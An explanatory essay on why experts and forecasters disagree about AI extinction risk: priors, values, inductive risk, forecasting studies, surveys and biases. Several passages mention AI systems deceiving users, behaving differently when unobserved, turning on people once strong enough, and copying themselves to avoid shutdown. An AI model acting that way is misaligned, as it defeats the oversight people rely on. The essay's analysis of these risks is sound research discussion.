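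Maya and Felix now disagree about how much Maya should trust herself. More facts about the coin could still bring their estimates together, but they have no easy way to settle the question about Maya. Each can say that the other's argument is plainly wrong, that the other hasn't understood the reply, or that the other is overconfident, but Yudkowsky warned that creationists say all of these things about scientists.

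Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in front of an audience in June 2011. Afterwards, according to *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, Hanson still thought it quite unlikely that one team could find an innovation that would take its AI from tiny to dominant within weeks. Fifteen years later, Kokotajlo and Erdil were arguing about a related question.

The exchange revealed what each man was relying on, without establishing that either was irrational. Some of it was hard to put into an argument. *Analyzing disagreements*, a page of notes, quotes a list of such hidden sources, including intuitions that are hard to put into words, assumptions absorbed from a profession, and emotional commitment to a conclusion. An economist and someone who has spent years imagining other kinds of mind could both reason carefully and still find different comparisons natural.

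### Can rational people have different priors?

Aumann's theorem doesn't apply to people who start from different priors. Suppose that before looking at the evidence, Iris gives odds of 1:1 that advanced AI is dangerous, while Hugo gives 1:1000. They then agree that the evidence they see is ten times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it isn't. Iris moves to 10:1, or about 91%, and Hugo to 10:1000, or about 1%. Both have updated correctly. If they have the same values and a risk threshold of 5%, Hugo will build AI and Iris won't.

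More evidence would bring them closer. After three independent pieces of evidence this strong, Iris would be at 99.9% and Hugo at 50%. After five, Hugo would be at 99%. But they may have to decide before they have that much evidence, and the clearest evidence that a superintelligence would kill everyone might arrive too late to use.

Whether Iris and Hugo can both be rational depends on what makes a prior rational. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. On this view, which Aumann cites, different priors would be a mistake. At the opposite extreme, some theorists treat a prior like a taste, which nobody can criticise. Cowen and Hanson point out that this would make almost any belief rational. For example, a person could rationally be nearly certain that the moon is hollow if their prior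 made it likely enough.

Permissivism is the more moderate view that the same evidence can sometimes make more than one response rational. The philosopher Roger White objected to it in 2005. Suppose a juror's evidence would allow a rational person to believe either that the defendant is guilty or that he is innocent. White asked why the juror should bother to weigh the evidence if she could take a pill that gave her one of the two beliefs at random. Both beliefs would be equally rational, and careful thought seems no better than the pill at finding the truth if it could lead to either one.

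A permissivist can reply that the juror has her own standards for weighing evidence, such as how strongly to prefer simple explanations, and that she thinks these standards tend to lead to the truth. A belief produced by the pill would not be based on those standards. White's challenge then takes a different form that is harder to answer, because the juror must explain why she trusts her own standards over others that she admits are equally rational.

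Cowen and Hanson raise a similar worry about where priors come from. If Mary thinks nature could just as easily have given her John's prior, and John hers, she has little reason to favour the one she got. Some priors about AI look vulnerable to this argument. Matthew Barnett compares AI to aeroplanes and anaesthesia, while Charlie Guthmann compares humans facing AI to chimpanzees facing the first humans. Someone who finds one comparison more natural only because of what they studied at university should wonder whether that is a good reason to accept it.

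Still, people need some starting point, and there is no agreed method for finding the right prior for an unprecedented technology. If White is correct, at least one of Iris and Hugo is wrong, but we can't infer from that which one, or whether either was careless. Permissivism is also much easier to accept for small differences. Estimates of 5% and 10% could plausibly both be rational on the same evidence, but this is less plausible for estimates of 1% and 91%.

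Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, argues that being rational includes allowing for our imperfect responses to evidence. Iris and Hugo might therefore both move towards the middle, but they would first have to agree on where the middle is. The average of their probabilities is about 46%, while the geometric mean of their odds (the square root of the two odds multiplied together) gives a probability of about 24%. Someone willing to build only if the probability of catastrophe is below 30% would refuse if they used the average, but would build if they used the geometric mean.

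### When the same evidence pushes people apart

Iris and Hugo agreed about what their evidence showed, but people often don't. *Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) describes two people who hear someone argue that humans are changing the climate. The first thinks the speaker usually tells the truth, and the second thinks the speaker usually says the opposite of the truth. The argument makes the first more confident that humans are changing the climate and the second less confident. Hearing more from the same speaker makes them disagree more.

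The same could happen when an AI company warns that its own systems are dangerous. Suppose that Iris and Hugo now both start out thinking there is a 50% chance that the systems are dangerous. Iris thinks such a warning is three times as likely if they are dangerous. Hugo thinks the warnings are advertising and that a company with a dangerous system would keep quiet, so he considers a warning three times as likely if the systems are safe. After one warning, Iris is at 75% and Hugo is at 25%. After a second, if they treat it as independent of the first, Iris is at 90% and Hugo is at 10%.

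Neither has broken the rules of probability. Nielsen and Stewart likewise conclude that even people who update perfectly can keep disagreeing, or disagree more, as their shared evidence increases. This doesn't contradict Aumann, because a prior in his theorem covers every relevant possibility, including how likely a company is to issue a warning. Two people who both say 50% may have very different priors in this wider sense.

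Some evidence has no effect on a dispute because both sides expected it. Oktar and colleagues give an example from astronomy. People who thought the earth was at the centre of the universe expected the stars to look the same size all year, because they believed the stars' distance from us never changed. People who thought the earth went round the sun expected this too, because they believed the stars were extremely far away. The stars' size therefore couldn't settle the dispute, though observations of Venus could help.

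Good behavior by today's chatbots may not settle the disagreement. A person who thinks alignment is easy expects it, but so does a person who fears that AI systems will turn against people only once they are strong enough to win. To make progress, the two would have to find something they predict differently, such as how a system behaves when it has good reason to think nobody is watching.

### How the cost of a mistake should matter

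Values can properly affect how much evidence a person wants before acting, though they can't make a catastrophe more or less probable. Philosophers discuss this under the name inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that scientists must make value judgements when they decide whether to accept a hypothesis, because no amount of evidence makes it certain. He thought they should demand much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

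Suppose Ruth and Tom agree that there is a 10% chance that building an AI system would lead to catastrophe, or odds of 1:9. Ruth would build it at that risk, but Tom would build it only if the risk were below 1%, or odds of 1:99. He therefore needs further evidence that is more than 11 times as likely if the system is safe as if it would lead to catastrophe. If they got such evidence, both would lower their estimates by the same amount. Tom demands more evidence of safety than Ruth, even though they agree on the probability of catastrophe, because he thinks a catastrophe would be so much worse than losing the benefits of AI.

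Many statements about AI risk combine a probability with a judgement about how large a probability must be to matter. Nathan Lambert thinks complete extinction is too improbable to be worth discussing. Someone else could share his estimate and still consider extinction well worth discussing, because even a much smaller chance would worry them. Similarly, two people who disagree about whether AI is safe may agree about the probability of catastrophe but disagree about how low it must be for AI to count as safe.

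The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. This would keep the two questions apart, which is a good reason for people who argue about AI to state their probabilities. But Rudner had already pointed out that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% has accepted that 10% is the right figure, and has had to decide that the evidence for it was good enough.

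The philosopher Heather Douglas has argued that such decisions occur throughout research. In one of her examples, studies of whether the toxic chemical dioxin causes cancer in rats required pathologists to judge whether abnormal tissue on slides was cancerous. Experts who looked at the same slides counted different numbers of cancers. In a borderline case, someone more worried about missing a danger has a reason to count the slide as cancer, while someone more worried about needless regulation has a reason not to.

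Douglas distinguishes this from treating a value as evidence. Wanting a chemical to be harmless does not justify a researcher in concluding that it is. Similarly, an AI researcher who believes the chance of catastrophe is 10% but says it is 30% to frighten politicians into acting has misreported her belief, even if her motives are good.

People who test AI systems have to classify borderline cases. Suppose a tester reads 100 conversations and finds four in which the system clearly deceived the user and ten that she could interpret either way. If she fears missing a danger, she may report a deception rate of 14%. If she fears a false alarm, she may report 4%. Suppose one reader sees only the first figure and another sees only the second. Both could reason perfectly and still reach different estimates of the risk. The tester can prevent this by publishing both counts and explaining how she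 classified the doubtful cases.

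## What do studies find when they separate values from beliefs?

In the imaginary examples, Ruth and Tom differ only in their values, and Iris and Hugo differ only in their priors. Real people can differ in both, and they rarely say which difference matters more. Researchers have tried to find out in several ways, including eight weeks of supervised argument and computer analysis of podcasts.

### Twenty-two people argue for eight weeks

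The most intensive of these studies grew out of a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting world events) to estimate the risk from various threats to humanity, and gave them incentives to share persuasive arguments. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years, but neither persuaded the other much about extinction.

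In April and May 2023 the institute ran a follow-up on AI alone to find out what was driving the disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the results, and the journal Risk Analysis published an article on the project, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in 2025. The follow-up is also relevant to Scott Alexander's July 2023 criticism of the tournament. He suspected that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about extinction before and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while discussing a dozen other questions.

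The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and explained their reasoning well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The organisers expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended or approved people for this group.

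Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, made forecasts and argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which both had to summarise the other's views. The table shows the median answers.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned group |
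|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first estimate | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, final estimate | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields of thought by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
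| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The concerned group's median fell by five points, but the debate probably caused little of that. Of the six people in the group who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. One of those three went from 60% to 30%.

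Whether the remaining gap affects a person's decision depends on their values. Tom, whose risk threshold is 1%, would build AI if he believed the sceptics but not if he believed the concerned group. Ruth, whose threshold is 80%, would build it in either case.

The study defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which the population stayed below a million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. A future in which billions of people lived permanently under the rule of machines wouldn't qualify. One concerned participant lowered their estimate after deciding that AI was more likely to take over than to cause a catastrophe as defined. But the definition can't explain most of the gap, since the groups were also far apart on whether AI would kill most people.

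The two groups also seem to have understood each other's arguments. When the organisers asked everyone for the best arguments on each side, the lists mostly matched. Both groups reported, for example, that the sceptics thought it very hard to kill every human, and that the concerned group thought alignment a hard technical problem. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the concerned group's first argument for its own side, that survival would require many things to go right, was missing from the sceptics' list of that side's arguments.

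The sceptics also attributed to the concerned group the argument that people should be very cautious about extreme dangers, even unlikely ones. The concerned group itself put much less emphasis on this argument for a low risk threshold. They had less need of it because they thought the danger was fairly likely.

It isn't unusual for people to discuss a disagreement for eight weeks without changing their minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in such projects whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% no, and 41% said it was complicated.

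### What would change their minds

The organisers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of them questions whose answers would be known by 2030. For the best of these, participants then estimated how likely each event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened.

The best crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For example, a sceptic whom the study calls Blake put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and a participant it calls Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If testers found these abilities, Blake's estimate would barely change and Yael's would rise to 30.5%, widening the gap to about 30 points. If they didn't, Yael's would fall to 19.4%, narrowing the gap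 to about 19 points.

Blake thought there was a 15% chance that testers would find the abilities, and Yael a 31.5% chance. The study's combined figure was 22%. If we weight the two possible gaps by that figure, Blake and Yael can expect to be about 21.7 points apart in 2030, one point closer than they started. Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.5 points and say the crux removes about 5% of the disagreement. The expected narrowing comes entirely from the case in which testers don't find the abilities and Yael becomes slightly less concerned.

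The sceptics' low estimates guaranteed that the figure would be small, so 5% doesn't show that facts hardly matter to the dispute. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect a 20% chance of soon raising that estimate to 1% or more, because that alone would imply a risk of at least 0.2% today. Most of the century also comes after 2030. Two people could therefore disagree only about facts and still find no question that would settle much of their dispute within seven years.

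Some popular topics turned out to be poor cruxes. Learning whether AI had sped up American economic growth by 2030, or whether governments required tests before companies released new models, wouldn't have changed the median estimate in either group. Changes in other people's views would have had more effect. If at least three of five named alignment researchers had halved their own estimates, the median concerned participant would have fallen to 6%, while the median sceptic would have stayed at 0.1%. The sceptics would have responded more to superforecasters, and their median would have risen to 1% if superforecasters as a group had become more worried.

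This could be conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would take such a change as a sign of surprising new evidence. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over who should referee their debate for the same reason, as each side trusted different people to recognise good evidence.

### A thousand years instead of eighty

The groups' forecasts were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average wellbeing below four on a ten-point scale. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. The main point of 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), which is based on an interview with Karger, is that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years.

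How reassuring this is depends on whom one counts. Nadia counts only people now alive and has no direct interest in what happens in 2600, so for her the groups still disagree about nearly everything that matters. Owen cares whether humanity survives, whenever the danger comes. If extinction makes up much of the sceptics' 30%, he should find their forecast almost as alarming as the other group's, though it would give him much longer to prepare. He may therefore see the disagreement as mainly about timing.

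Rosenberg and colleagues attribute the remaining gap mainly to different expectations and views of how the world works. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others, as when humans spread across the continents and many large mammals died out. The concerned group also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, whereas the sceptics wanted evidence of AI systems actually doing dangerous things.

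A commenter on the summary suggested that this last difference might come from the positions themselves, since someone who says the future will be like the past can point to the record, while someone who predicts a break with it has to supply a theory. If so, the concerned participants might be as wary of long arguments as anyone else when the subject isn't AI. The study covered only AI, so it can't test this.

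The project tested four explanations: poor engagement between the groups, different short-term forecasts, different long-term forecasts, and different worldviews. It didn't test different values. Rosenberg and colleagues do mention that "non-epistemic factors" might shape people's beliefs, but they mean motivated reasoning, which is different from wanting different outcomes. Leaving out values makes sense in a study of why people give different probabilities, since values shouldn't affect those. But it also means we can't learn from the study how much values contribute to disagreements about what to do.

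Some participants' remarks suggest that separating values from beliefs would be informative. One sceptic said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that governments should respond to a 1% chance that AI kills 60% of humanity the same way as to a 25% chance, since both are far too high. This person's probability differed from the concerned group's by a factor of 25, but they apparently agreed about policy. The report also notes that some participants might not regard it as bad if AI displaced humans as the main force shaping the future, so two people could both have answered "2045" when asked when this would happen, even if one dreaded it and the other welcomed it.

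### Taking podcasts apart

*Why They Disagree* covers hundreds of people, compared with 22 in the adversarial collaboration, and includes what they said about values. But it relies on what guests chose to say on Lex Fridman's podcast, whereas the adversarial collaboration questioned its participants closely about probabilities.

The method uses three language models, two working independently and a third that reconciles their results. From summaries of the interviews, they extract each conclusion a guest reached about AI and the premises behind it. They also add unstated premises that the guest's argument needs, then sort all the premises into five types.

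| Type of premise | What it asserts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Something is or was the case | Formal proofs of safety never give complete certainty (Roman Yampolskiy) |
| Forecast | Something will happen | Superintelligence will arrive gradually (Yann LeCun) |
| Causal | One thing leads to another | Gradual progress lets engineers add safeguards as they go (LeCun) |
| Definitional | What a term means or covers | Claims that nobody can test are religious speculation (Marc Andreessen) |
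| Evaluative | Something is good, bad or required | Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof (Andreessen) |

Next, the models pair every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one by a different speaker and check whether one person could consistently hold both. If not, they identify the conflicting premises and determine which conflicts are roots, meaning those that would remain even if the speakers settled all the others. The models found seven conflicts between LeCun and Yampolskiy about extinction, three of which were roots. One was about a forecast, whether AI will improve gradually. Another was causal, about whether good AI systems could stop rogue ones. The third was factual, about whether the history of countermeasures to new technologies applies to a danger that allows no second chance.

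People mention facts much more often than values, so a raw count of conflicts would be misleading. The study corrects for this by comparing each type's share of conflicts with its share of premises. Suppose an optimist and a pessimist use ten premises between them, and two are evaluative. If conflicts arose at random, about 20% of them would be evaluative. A much higher share would suggest that values divide the pair more than we would expect from how often they use evaluative premises.

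The current version, from September 2026, analyses 1,943 conclusions, including 209 about existential risk, 120 about jobs and 98 about human relationships. Opponents on existential risk and jobs disagreed mainly about causal premises and forecasts, and rarely about current facts. Definitions and values played a larger part in the dispute about relationships. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the AI companion company Replika, cited measured falls in loneliness among users. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute the measurements but questioned whether feeling less lonely because of an artificial partner is the good people wanted in the first place.

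The contrast is plausible, but the evidence for the values half of it is weak. The relationships debate had a larger share of evaluative conflicts, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. That share is also based on fewer disputes, because the models classified only 265 of 1,030 opposing pairs (26%) as real contradictions, compared with 7,526 of 9,182 (82%) for existential risk. Even the larger sample provides less evidence than its size suggests, because all those pairs come from fewer than 200 conclusions, each of which appears in dozens of pairs. The study's statistical analysis accounts for this.

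The paper calls the risk to relationships "S-risk", a term that usually means a risk of suffering on an enormous scale. Yampolskiy used it in the usual sense on the podcast. The paper's finding about values concerns AI companions, so it doesn't show that people who worry about vast suffering have unusual values.

### What changed between versions

The first version of the study, from December 2025, covered existential risk and jobs but not relationships. According to its abstract, neither debate "involves significant disagreements on moral values". The new version still emphasises causes and forecasts in both debates, but in one of its examples, values also matter in the debate about jobs. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs. Their disagreement stems partly from two causal questions, including whether displaced workers will find new work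 without government help. It also stems from two questions of value: whether the change is worth the loss of stability, and whether the government should step in even if most people gain.

Altman and Dalio were partly arguing about what to do, whereas LeCun and Yampolskiy were arguing about whether AI could be controlled, which is a question about causes and forecasts. If someone had asked LeCun and Yampolskiy what chance of extinction would be worth taking for a cure for cancer, the same method might have found a conflict of values. The study's result for existential risk is therefore better evidence of what the guests chose to discuss than of why they would support different policies.

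The models' judgements also changed between versions. An earlier analysis found a single root for LeCun and Yampolskiy's disagreement, whether people can control AI through design, and classified it as factual. The new one found three roots of three different types. Guests left more than 90% of their moral premises unstated in the earlier analysis, and 42.5% of their evaluative premises unstated in the new one. The guests' words hadn't changed, so much of the difference must come from how readily the models filled in what people left out. Two human coders checked a sample of thirty speakers and were largely satisfied with the latest results, but they were checking whether the models read the summaries correctly, which can't reveal what the speakers valued and never said.

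Two of the method's rules affect how many conflicts of values it can find. The first counts two conclusions as a disagreement only if nobody could consistently hold both. This excludes differences of emphasis, and many differences in values are of that kind. For example, one guest may dwell on the cures AI could bring and another on the risk of losing everything, yet each could accept everything the other says and weigh it differently.

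The second rule has the opposite effect, because "evaluative" covers more than terminal values. Andreessen's demand for extraordinary proof is a standard for judging evidence, and someone who rejects it might still want the same future he does. The study acknowledges that its categories don't separate such disputes from ordinary ones. Its count of evaluative conflicts therefore misses some disagreements about what people ultimately want and includes some about other things.

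### Does ignorance explain the sceptics?

If people disagree mainly in their beliefs, one side may know less than the other. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The 111 who replied rated how well they knew various technical terms and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

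Many respondents didn't know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means to them, such as staying switched on. Only 21% said they knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The abstract wrongly says that only 21% had heard of it.) People who knew the term better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated. "Scalable oversight" means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew that term, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

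Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Part of the correlation may reflect a small group of AI safety researchers, who made up 9% of the sample and mostly came from a single fellowship programme. They know the vocabulary from their work, and few people would choose that work if they thought there was no danger.

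Worry could also lead to knowledge, since people read about what frightens them. A similar survey about astrology would probably find that people who know what a "trine" is are the least likely to call horoscopes nonsense. That wouldn't show that the doubters are irrational or that learning more would change their minds. A busy engineer who has heard an outline of the case for AI catastrophe and found it far-fetched may reasonably spend no more time on it. But the correlation between knowledge and worry doesn't show whether she is right, and if the stakes are as high as others say, a few hours' reading would be worth her time.

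Two studies give better evidence on what happens when sceptics learn more. Field gave each participant a short text. Some got a warning by Stuart Russell, a well-known AI researcher, and others a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but too little to establish that the texts had any effect, and a few minutes' reading is a weak test. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and questioned several experts on AI risk, and their median estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%. Machine learning researchers might respond differently from superforecasters, but people can clearly know the arguments and still doubt them.

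The survey also found that the more worried participants knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. A sceptic who argued from this that fear of AI comes from not understanding how it works would be making the same mistakes.

Unlike the other two studies, Field's survey asked what people wanted as well as what they believed. Participants could say that we should never build AGI, build it eventually but not soon, build it soon, or develop it as fast as possible. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), people who wanted AGI soon rated the statement that we can always turn AI off at 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted it rated it at 1.8. We would expect this pattern if beliefs about control largely determine the policies people favour, but also if people who want AGI for other reasons find it comfortable to believe that AI can always be turned off.

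One statement came closer to measuring values: some AI systems, now or in the future, may have a welfare of their own that we should care about. Overall, 57% of respondents agreed, and people's answers had little connection with their other beliefs about AI. Agreement also depends partly on the factual question of whether a machine could have experiences at all, so it isn't a pure measure of values. The survey included nothing about future generations, or about how large a risk would be acceptable in return for AI's benefits.

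### How bad people think extinction would be

The best-known research on what the public thinks of extinction is *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), which is not about AI. In it, the psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber adapted a thought experiment by Derek Parfit and asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Nearly everyone can agree on how to rank these, so it is more revealing to ask which step is worse, the one from no catastrophe to 80% or the one from 80% to 100%.

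Going from no catastrophe to one that kills 80% of people causes four times as many deaths as going from there to extinction, so someone who counts only the people now alive should judge the first step worse. Someone who gives full weight to future generations should judge the second worse, because survivors could rebuild and extinction is permanent. The 2,507 British and American participants across several studies generally agreed that humanity should prevent extinction. But when Schubert and colleagues asked, without further comment, which step was worse, most people chose the first.

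This result favors Matthew Barnett, who counts only people alive today when he argues for accelerating AI. If most of the public also thinks mainly of the victims, his values are closer to ordinary ones than Owen's are, and it would be odd to treat them as a sign that he is confused.

But people's answers changed with the description. More of them thought the second step was worse when Schubert and colleagues told them about the long-term consequences, or when the catastrophe made people infertile instead of killing them. When the survivors could look forward to a far better world than today's, most people said extinction was uniquely bad. In their first answers, they seem to have overlooked the future rather than decided that it doesn't matter. Barnett can't count all of them as allies, since many appear to hold Owen's values once someone describes what humanity would lose.

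Here too, a difference in forecasts can look like a difference in values. Two people who care equally about future generations may give different answers about extinction if one expects a wonderful future and the other expects a few more centuries much like our own.

### The same words, different trade-offs

All of this research has trouble measuring how strongly people value things. A person who says the second step is worse hasn't said by how much. Suppose two people both say this, and both think a good AI outcome would be as good as the death of 80% of humanity would be bad. Call that amount 1. For the first person, the step from 80% to 100% adds a loss of 1.1, so extinction is a loss of 2.1 and the risk threshold is 1/3.1, or about 32%. For the second, the step adds a loss of 1,000, so extinction is a loss of 1,001 and the threshold is about 0.1%. They gave the same answer to Schubert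 and colleagues' question, but they would choose differently about AI at any probability of extinction between 0.1% and 32%.

This problem is worse in the podcast study, which would record both people as believing that extinction is bad and find no conflict. A five-point agreement scale would also hide the difference. To reveal it, researchers would have to ask a large sample about risk thresholds, as the poll on the Effective Altruism Forum did with a handful of readers.

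The samples are also unrepresentative. The adversarial collaboration chose people because they disagreed about probabilities, so it was bound to find a large disagreement about them. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and those who cared about AI safety may have been the most willing to reply. Among the guests who discussed AI's risks in the first version of *Why They Disagree*, more than 60% were academics or technology executives, and about 88% were men.

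People who argue in public also choose which of their reasons to give. *Why They Disagree* analyses only the reasoning that speakers expressed, and warns that this may differ from what led them to their opinions. An executive might accept a 10% risk of extinction for a longer life, or be content for machines to replace humanity, but would find it much easier to tell a podcast audience that the risk is low than to say so.

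## Is there evidence that one side reasons worse than the other?

People on each side of the AI debate often accuse the other of falling for a psychological bias or believing whatever suits its interests. To support the charge, a critic needs evidence that the bias affects the other side more. A bias that affects both sides equally is no reason to trust one over the other.

### Biases that could make people too calm

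In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) used decades of psychology experiments to explain why so few people were trying to prevent global catastrophes. He wrote mostly about biases that lead to complacency, but the same biases can also lead to excessive fear. The table describes six of them, with examples of how each could push someone's view of AI in either direction.

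| Bias | What an experiment found | How it could favour building AI | How it could favour stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability: judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind | People thought accidents killed as many people as disease, which kills about 16 times as many | Nobody remembers a human extinction | Everybody remembers films about killer robots |
| Anchoring: staying too close to the first number one hears | A wheel of fortune landed on 15 or 65. People who saw 15 guessed that African countries made up 25% of the UN, and people who saw 65 guessed 45% | A colleague says the risk is 0.1% | A colleague says it is 90% |
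| Conjunction fallacy: finding a detailed story more likely than a simpler one it includes | 89% of students thought an outspoken philosophy graduate more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller | A detailed plan for keeping AI safe sounds convincing | A detailed story about an AI takeover sounds convincing |
| Affect heuristic: letting a general feeling decide separate questions | People who learned that a technology had greater benefits also thought it less risky | Hope for new medicines makes AI seem safe | Dislike of technology companies makes AI seem dangerous |
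| Scope neglect: ignoring how large a number is | People would pay about $80 to save 2,000 birds and $88 to save 200,000 | Eight billion deaths feel little worse than a million | The millions whom AI might cure are only a number |
| Overconfidence | When people gave ranges they were 98% sure of, the truth fell outside 43% of the time | Someone calls extinction a one-in-a-million chance | Someone calls it certain |

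Yudkowsky admits to some of these errors. He once gave a 90% chance that someone would develop AI between 2005 and 2025, and later called this "complete gibberish". When he first thought about future technologies, he expected the greatest benefits from AI and didn't worry about it at all, which he now attributes to the affect heuristic.

Yudkowsky also describes an experiment in which smoke came under the door of a room. People who were alone reported it 75% of the time. When two actors sat in the room and ignored the smoke, people reported it only 10% of the time. He thinks many people ignore existential risks because they see everyone else looking calm and conclude that there is no emergency. But someone whose friends are all terrified of AI may be just as quick to trust their alarm.

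Other people who fear AI have suggested further explanations for complacency. People may confuse a forecaster's caution, which means predicting little change, with an engineer's, which means designing a bridge for much heavier lorries than she expects. Someone who predicts modest effects from AI may then feel prudent without preparing for anything worse. People may also be waiting for an unmistakable warning that will never come. A manager whose career depends on AI may avoid thinking about its dangers, and a junior researcher may keep quiet because senior colleagues seem relaxed.

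Each of these causes probably affects some people, but listing them doesn't show how common they are. None of the experiments in Yudkowsky's chapter compared people who fear AI with people who don't, and he noted that psychologists had not yet done experiments on existential risk. He also warned that any true but uncomfortable idea will seem to match at least one known reasoning error, so a critic who looks for a bias will usually find one.

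### Biases that could make people too worried

Critics often accuse people who fear AI of repeating an old religious pattern. In an abstract for the 2008 Global Catastrophic Risks Conference in Oxford, James Hughes proposed to discuss "millennialist" biases. Millennialism is the belief that a sudden upheaval will soon transform the world, and Hughes thought it took recognisable forms across cultures.

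Some fears about AI resemble prophecies of the apocalypse, and the failure of all those prophecies is a reason to give these fears a low prior probability. But the resemblance doesn't show how biased anyone is. Hopes that AI will soon abolish disease and death also fit the pattern, since millennialists often expect a paradise after the upheaval. If the pattern counts against Yudkowsky, it also counts against many of the people who want to build AI quickly.

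Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, makes a similar complaint in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he accuses "doomers" of using language that sounds like religion or science fiction. Häggström replies that nobody could discuss Amodei's own ambition, to create "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", without sounding like science fiction. Amodei also thinks that people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often tidy theoretical arguments turn out to be wrong. His experience could give him a real advantage here, but Häggström wants him to say which step in the argument for catastrophe fails, and why.

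Critics also accuse people who fear AI of groupthink. Many of these people learned the arguments from the same few writers, and their friends and colleagues often agree with them. If fifty people all relied on one person's reasoning, their agreement is hardly better evidence than that person's opinion alone. The same is true of fifty engineers who picked up their optimism from one another at work. To show that groupthink affects one side more, someone would have to find out how many people on each side reached their opinions independently.

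Critics also accuse both sides of believing what benefits them financially. Barnett co-founded Mechanize, a company that hopes to automate all valuable work, and he could become very rich if it succeeds. Yudkowsky works for a nonprofit that depends on donors who fear AI. Each can answer that his views came first. By his own account, Barnett was publicly criticising arguments about AI risk in 2023, before he planned to start a company. Yudkowsky says that in 2001 he told his institute's main funder, who had been paying for rapid progress towards powerful AI, that alignment might be a problem. If these accounts are right, money didn't create their views, but it could still make them less willing to give them up.

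In a 2026 essay, Kumar, Themelis and colleagues argue that writers, artists and academics accept weak arguments against AI because it threatens their income and status. One of their examples is the claim that chatbots are an environmental disaster. By their figures, a year of heavy use produces about 11 kg of carbon dioxide, compared with 14 tonnes for the average American. They say data centres had existed for decades, but people began to worry about them only when they disliked AI for other reasons.

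If the figures are right, they count against the claim about chatbots. They are weaker evidence of motivated reasoning, because data centres are also growing much faster than before, which gives people an honest reason for new concern. The essay is mainly about critics who call AI unreliable, wasteful or a form of theft. It includes extinction among the dangers worth taking seriously, so it offers little support for the view that people fear extinction because their careers are threatened.

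### Does intelligence protect people from bias?

Häggström suspects Amodei of motivated reasoning, though he considers him unusually intelligent. He thinks Amodei is driven more by glory and ambition than by profit, and he worries that Bostrom's arguments for an early launch will encourage Amodei. Häggström's main evidence is the end of Amodei's essay, which he reads as showing that Amodei sees himself as a superhero. This is his impression of one person, and it can't show that Amodei's estimates are wrong. But psychologists have tested his more general claim that intelligence doesn't reliably protect people from motivated reasoning.

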